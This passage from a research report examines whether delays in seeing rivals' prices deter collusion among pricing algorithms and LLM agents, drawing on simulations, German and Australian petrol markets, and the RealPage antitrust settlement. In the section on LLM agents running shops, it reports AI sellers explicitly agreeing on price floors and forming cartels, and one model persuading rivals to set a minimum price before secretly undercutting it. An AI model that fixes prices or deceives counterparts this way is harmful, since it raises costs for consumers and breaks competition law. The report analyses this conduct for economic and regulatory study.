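If the agents set prices through habit and anchoring, they should not respond to the forced cut, and settled prices should change little. Repeating the earlier test for habits at each lag, by multiplying all amounts of money by 10, would help confirm this explanation. Opening prices need separate treatment because a lag could also slow the decline from a high opening price.

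Misreading would be easiest to recognise from its timing. Suppose the lag is five periods, the list is undated, and one seller cuts its price in period 1 only. The rival sees the low price just before period 7 and matches it, although the first seller returned to its old price in period 2. The first seller sees this response just before period 13 and may treat it as a new attack. If both sellers copy the latest price they see, they will take turns repeating the cut every six periods indefinitely.

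Small models may be especially prone to this. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, 16 of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B opened at exactly that price at least 97% of the time. The line had nothing to do with the rival's behavior. An old price in the prompt could influence a model's choice in a similar way, even with a date beside it.

Copies with no forced cut would show how often price wars start without one. In a related test, Tran and Yu told traders to punish a rival for trading too aggressively, but showed them only total orders, which included random ones. The traders often punished when nobody had broken the agreement, and barely responded when somebody had. A model that can't match late prices with its own sales could make similar mistakes, even though late prices are not random.

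### Errors that would spoil the test

Several mistakes could produce a convincing but wrong result:

- Ending the test too soon. Tran and Yu usually followed prompted pricing agents for six periods after a cut. With a lag of 20, that would make every agent look as though it doesn't punish, including one told to do so.
- Using the wrong baseline. An ordinary competitor with late data also responds late, and may not respond at all if it knows that the cut has ended. Agents told to maximise only current profit need to be tested at every lag.
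- Overlooking sales figures, which can reveal a cut before the price data do. Some markets should delay sales and profit figures as well.
- Changing other parts of the prompt along with the lag, such as the format of the price history, which affected prices in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues.
- Testing cuts that wouldn't tempt anyone. Near the Nash price, a cut loses money without any punishment. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) also calculates that if products differ enough (μ above about 0.5), no cut from the monopoly price raises current profit by even 10%.
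- Treating several cuts in one session as independent evidence. They share the same history and notes, so the number of sessions matters more than the number of cuts.
- Choosing which sessions to test after looking at the results. The rule for what counts as a settled high price should be fixed in advance.

The experiment would also need many more sessions than the original audit. The price index for GPT-5.2 varied widely between Tran and Yu's eight sessions. With that much variation, and separate sessions for each lag, estimating the difference between two lags to within 0.3 would take more than 60 sessions per lag. Their 14 sessions of GPT-5.2 runs and tests cost $109, or about $8 each. At that rate, 60 sessions at each of the four lags would cost about $2,000 for one version of the prompt, plus the cost of following the agents for longer after each cut. Starting all four lags from the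 same saved markets should reduce the number of sessions needed.

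## Applying the findings to real markets and to rules on the age of data

The researcher chooses how late each price arrives in a simulation, but in a real market the delay depends on how often sellers check each other's prices and change their own, and on whether prices are public.

### From pricing periods to clock time

Some online sellers already try to profit from slow rivals. Conjeaud and colleagues quote the pricing software company Repricer, which tells sellers that most competitors adjust prices during business hours and recommends making the most aggressive moves "during their off-hours". Suppose a seller can change its price every hour and its rival's staff work from 9 am to 5 pm. A cut at 5 pm goes unanswered for 16 hours, as it would with an observation lag of k = 15. With δ = 0.95 per hour, 16 hours is just within the 18-period limit for the monopoly price in the standard logit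 market. A cut at 5 pm on a Friday goes unanswered for 64 hours, far beyond the limit.

But a seller with δ = 0.95 per hour would be implausibly impatient, valuing a dollar of profit tomorrow at 29 cents today. Frick points out that even δ = 0.99 per half-hour reduces the weight on profit a year away to about 10⁻⁷⁷. Applying the lag condition to a real market therefore requires knowing the delay in clock time and using a realistic discount rate.

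In the logit market, punishment can sustain the monopoly price if sellers weight profit at the start of the punishment at least 0.39 times as much as profit now. The table shows the weight on that later profit in four markets, first with δ = 0.95 per period and then with discounting only for interest of 10% a year. The last row is a hypothetical market in which landlords change rents daily but see each other's rents a year late.

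| Market | Pricing period | A cut goes unanswered for | Weight at δ = 0.95 per period | Weight at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German petrol stations | About 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.95 | 0.99999 |
| Western Australian petrol stations | 1 day | 1 day | 0.95 | 0.9997 |
| Online seller with a rival that reprices only in office hours | 1 hour | 16 hours | 0.44 | 0.9998 |
| Landlords with year-old data | 1 day | 1 year | Almost 0 | 0.91 |

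At 10% a year, all four weights are far above 0.39, in line with the earlier limit of nearly ten years. Sellers may have other reasons to be impatient, such as a manager's quarterly bonus, but these would have to be extreme for an overnight delay to matter. Repricer's advice makes more sense for sellers that aren't colluding. A seller that would have cut its price anyway earns more by doing so while its rivals can't respond.

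LLM agents may respond slowly because each call to a model costs money. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. That is 8 to 16 messages a day, and the model also uses them to order stock and negotiate with suppliers. A retailer with thousands of products would have more reason to limit its calls to a model.

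A firm that calls its LLM agent infrequently could still retaliate almost immediately against a rival's price cut if the agent wrote a simple rule, such as matching the lowest price, for an ordinary program to follow between calls. Without such a rule, a firm that calls its agent once a day in a market with hourly prices could leave a cut unanswered for up to 24 periods.

### Evidence from petrol stations

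Petrol stations provide the best field evidence on pricing algorithms and timing, although none of the main studies isolates the effect of an observation lag. The economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German stations as pricing software spread. According to Frick's summary, margins rose by almost a third when a station and its nearby competitors all adopted the software, but did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone.

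This suggests that the effect came from how the stations' prices interacted. If the software had merely estimated demand better, it should have helped lone adopters too. But the result doesn't show that stations punished each other's price cuts, because two stations using similar software might charge similar prices without either deterring the other. The study didn't vary the delay before stations saw each other's prices, so it can't show whether delayed data would have kept margins down.

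The increase in margins took about two years, or roughly 17,500 periods at one price an hour. The standard Q-learning sellers needed about 850,000 periods, which would take 97 years at that rate. So the German software probably didn't learn to collude in live trading the way those sellers do in simulations. Frick notes that human collusion has developed over a similar period. Margins may therefore have risen partly because managers were learning how to use the software.

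Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme offers evidence on timing and public prices. It requires fuel stations to reprice together once a day, so a station that cuts its price has a full day before its rivals can respond. If a delay that long undermined collusion, prices should have fallen. But Conjeaud and colleagues report that, after a long dispute between scholars and the Australian competition regulator, the academic consensus points to higher prices and tacit collusion.

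Germany also publishes petrol prices to help drivers compare stations, but lets each station choose when to change its price. Conjeaud and colleagues cite research by Montag and colleagues that found this system made the market more competitive. They see the contrast with FuelWatch as support for their simulations, in which collusion was more likely when sellers could see each other's prices and changed them at the same time.

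That explanation is plausible, but two schemes in different countries aren't enough to establish it. FuelWatch also limits how often prices change, and much of the evidence on it concerns people rather than algorithms. FuelWatch does show that prices can be high even with a one-day reaction lag, which fits the table above, but it leaves open how stations would behave if they saw each other's prices late.

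### LLM agents running shops

In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent lost money, partly because it sold some items below cost. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the staff fridge next to the store. The agent already had this information, so more current data wouldn't have helped.

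Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models did better. Prompts now told the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and it could check websites with a browser. The age of its price data therefore depended partly on when it last chose to check. An LLM seller with such tools partly sets its own observation lag and may not realise that its information is out of date.

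Anthropic also added a second agent to act as chief executive. It told the shopkeeper not to price anything below a 50% margin, a rule that doesn't depend on rivals' prices. Neither phase included another profit-seeking shop, so we can't tell from the project whether the agents would collude.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three to eight competing sellers. All paid the same wholesale prices, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the sellers still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

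Anthropic describes both results as collusion. The agreed price floors clearly were collusion, but the price matching is harder to interpret, because sellers of similar goods also match prices when they compete hard. Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were, and it didn't delay the listings or force a seller to cut its price. The result shows that agents can closely follow each other's public prices, but not that they punish price cuts.

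LLM sellers don't always honor an explicit agreement either. In July 2026, Andon Labs had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines in a simulation. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models could email each other under pseudonyms. Drinks cost them $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately lowered its own price to $2.14.

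Sol finished first with about $7,400, according to TechFeed, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. One contest can't show whether breaking the agreement was profitable, but it illustrates that sellers who agree on a price in writing still need to detect cheating, so late price data could affect them too.

Models may also differ in how readily they form cartels. In other business simulations described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it interacted more with other agents.

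### Age limits in the RealPage settlement

Legal scholars cited by Conjeaud and colleagues argue that autonomous algorithms can collude tacitly without breaking the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing. The government has a clearer case when competitors agree to share confidential data. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it helped competing landlords share such data and align their rents.

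According to the complaint reproduced in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), landlords' systems updated private lease data nightly, and RealPage provided rent recommendations daily. A rival's new lease could therefore influence a landlord's rents within about a day. RealPage itself estimated that it controlled at least 80% of the market for this kind of software.

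The Justice Department and RealPage reached a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it the following May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With narrow exceptions, RealPage's software can't use other owners' non-public data, however old, to recommend a rent. RealPage may still use such data to train the models that predict demand and lease renewals, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force.

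The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that these limits are based on the length of leases. Twelve months is the most common length, and only about 7% of leases are longer. The settlement therefore treats lease data at least 16 months old as no longer active. The settlement's text, the *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), also bars RealPage from showing landlords other owners' confidential data in its software "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age", with one exception for older market surveys.

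The 12-month rule thus limits training data, and the settlement doesn't rely on it to slow retaliation. The ban on using rivals' confidential data in live recommendations does more to prevent retaliation. If landlords instead received accurate data on each other's rents a year late, the earlier calculation suggests that patient ones could still deter price cuts.

A proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the landlords in the case, sets a stricter rule for Willow Bridge's own software. Under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), that software can't train on outside confidential data of any age. But Willow Bridge may also use products that meet the RealPage terms, so models trained on other owners' year-old data could still influence its rents.

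An older US policy relied more directly on the age of data. In health-care guidelines from 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would not normally challenge an exchange of price data if a third party managed it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers. Firms in other industries came to treat these conditions as a general safe harbour. Both agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2023. Doha Mekki, then a senior Justice Department official, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make old data more valuable to competitors.

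The lag condition doesn't support a three-month threshold either. In the logit market with a three-month delay, undercutting the monopoly price would be profitable only for a seller that valued profit a year away at no more than about 2% of the same profit today. Receiving noisy information in batches can even help sellers collude. The lysine cartel enforced its quotas with monthly figures. Combining several firms' data probably protected competition more than the three-month wait did, because combined data made it harder to tell which firm had cut its price.

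### Which sellers an age limit would restrain

An age limit on data can weaken punishment only if sellers have no faster way to detect a price cut. The RealPage settlement lets the software use public asking rents, advertised discounts and availability immediately, so rivals can find out the same day if a landlord openly lowers its rent. The settlement mainly hides the rents in signed leases and discounts that landlords negotiate privately. These are the secret price cuts that Stigler expected to undermine collusion, so the settlement may make it easier for a landlord to fill empty flats by quietly offering lower rents.

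Limiting the age of rivals' data has no direct effect on a seller that follows a fixed markup or keeps its opening price out of habit. Regulating such sellers requires rules about how their software sets prices. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software never recommended rents below a certain floor but could exceed the corresponding ceiling. Under the settlement, landlords must be able to let recommendations fall as far below the floor as they can rise above the ceiling. Landlords must also set their own limits for accepting recommendations automatically. These changes could lower rents even if no landlord was punishing another.

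A model trained on old data from a period of high rents may also use those rents as its baseline. The settlement reduces this risk by letting RealPage train only one model on other owners' confidential rents, the one that predicts whether tenants will accept a renewal offer.

Sellers that share a model present a different problem. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) asked the Justice Department how the settlement would stop RealPage from "setting common pricing rules". The department kept the terms after receiving eight public comments, according to the Federal Register's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026). The settlement stops RealPage from using the same artificial demand curve for different owners' buildings in the same metropolitan area, but competing landlords can still use the same software and prediction models.

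Rules on the age of rivals' data won't help if a shared model's advice keeps prices high, as in Cao and Hu's theory. Two landlords who separately ask the same LLM what rent to charge don't exchange any data, but they may still get similar answers because copies of a model often make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's software experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their code the same name.

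Similar behavior doesn't always raise prices, though. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A regulator concerned about shared models would need to test the prices the models recommend to competing sellers, as well as check what data the models use.

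### Random timing, averages and informed shoppers

Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that randomly varying when algorithms update their prices could reduce collusion. An online marketplace could control this timing. Shoppers would still see every current price, but some price cuts would reach them later. Sellers would also have to wait to adjust prices when their costs or stock change.

Platforms can also synchronise sellers by accident. If a marketplace processes all price changes in one hourly batch, sellers will update together without agreeing to. The same could happen if many firms schedule their LLM agents to run on the hour, or if their software responds to the same surge in demand. Avoiding this accidental synchronisation would be cheaper than adding a long delay.

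However, the benefit of random timing is uncertain. Independent clocks were associated with much lower prices among neural-network sellers, but Q-learning sellers that could see each other's current prices still colluded. No published experiment appears to have tested random timing with LLM agents. For now, relying on random timing would be risky in a market where sellers can check current prices at any time.

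Conjeaud and colleagues also propose that platforms give sellers average prices over time instead of rivals' current prices. Showing agents averages has lowered prices in experiments with both Q-learning and LLM agents, so this proposal has broader support. But if shoppers also saw only averages, they would have less reason to switch to a seller that lowered its price.

In the opening example of the two sellers, a one-period price cut raised the first seller's profit by 22% because customers saw it and switched. If customers instead chose between sellers using each one's average price over the last 20 periods, the cut would barely change that average. The seller would attract few new customers while earning less on each sale, and its profit for the period would fall by about 26%. A rule that made customers compare prices this way would remove the reward for competing, even if it was meant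 to prevent collusion.

The standard simulations can't measure this harm, because they assume customers always know every current price. Conjeaud and colleagues acknowledge that reducing transparency harms consumers, and recommend regulating how sellers collect prices, for instance by restricting scraping, the automated copying of prices from websites. Shoppers could then see current prices while sellers' software received only averages.

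Such a restriction would be hard to enforce against LLM agents that can open a web page as a shopper does. A firm could also pay people to check its main rivals' prices. The rule would be most effective for large online retailers, which can't check thousands of products by hand. It would do little in a local petrol market, where a manager can read a rival's price on the sign across the road.
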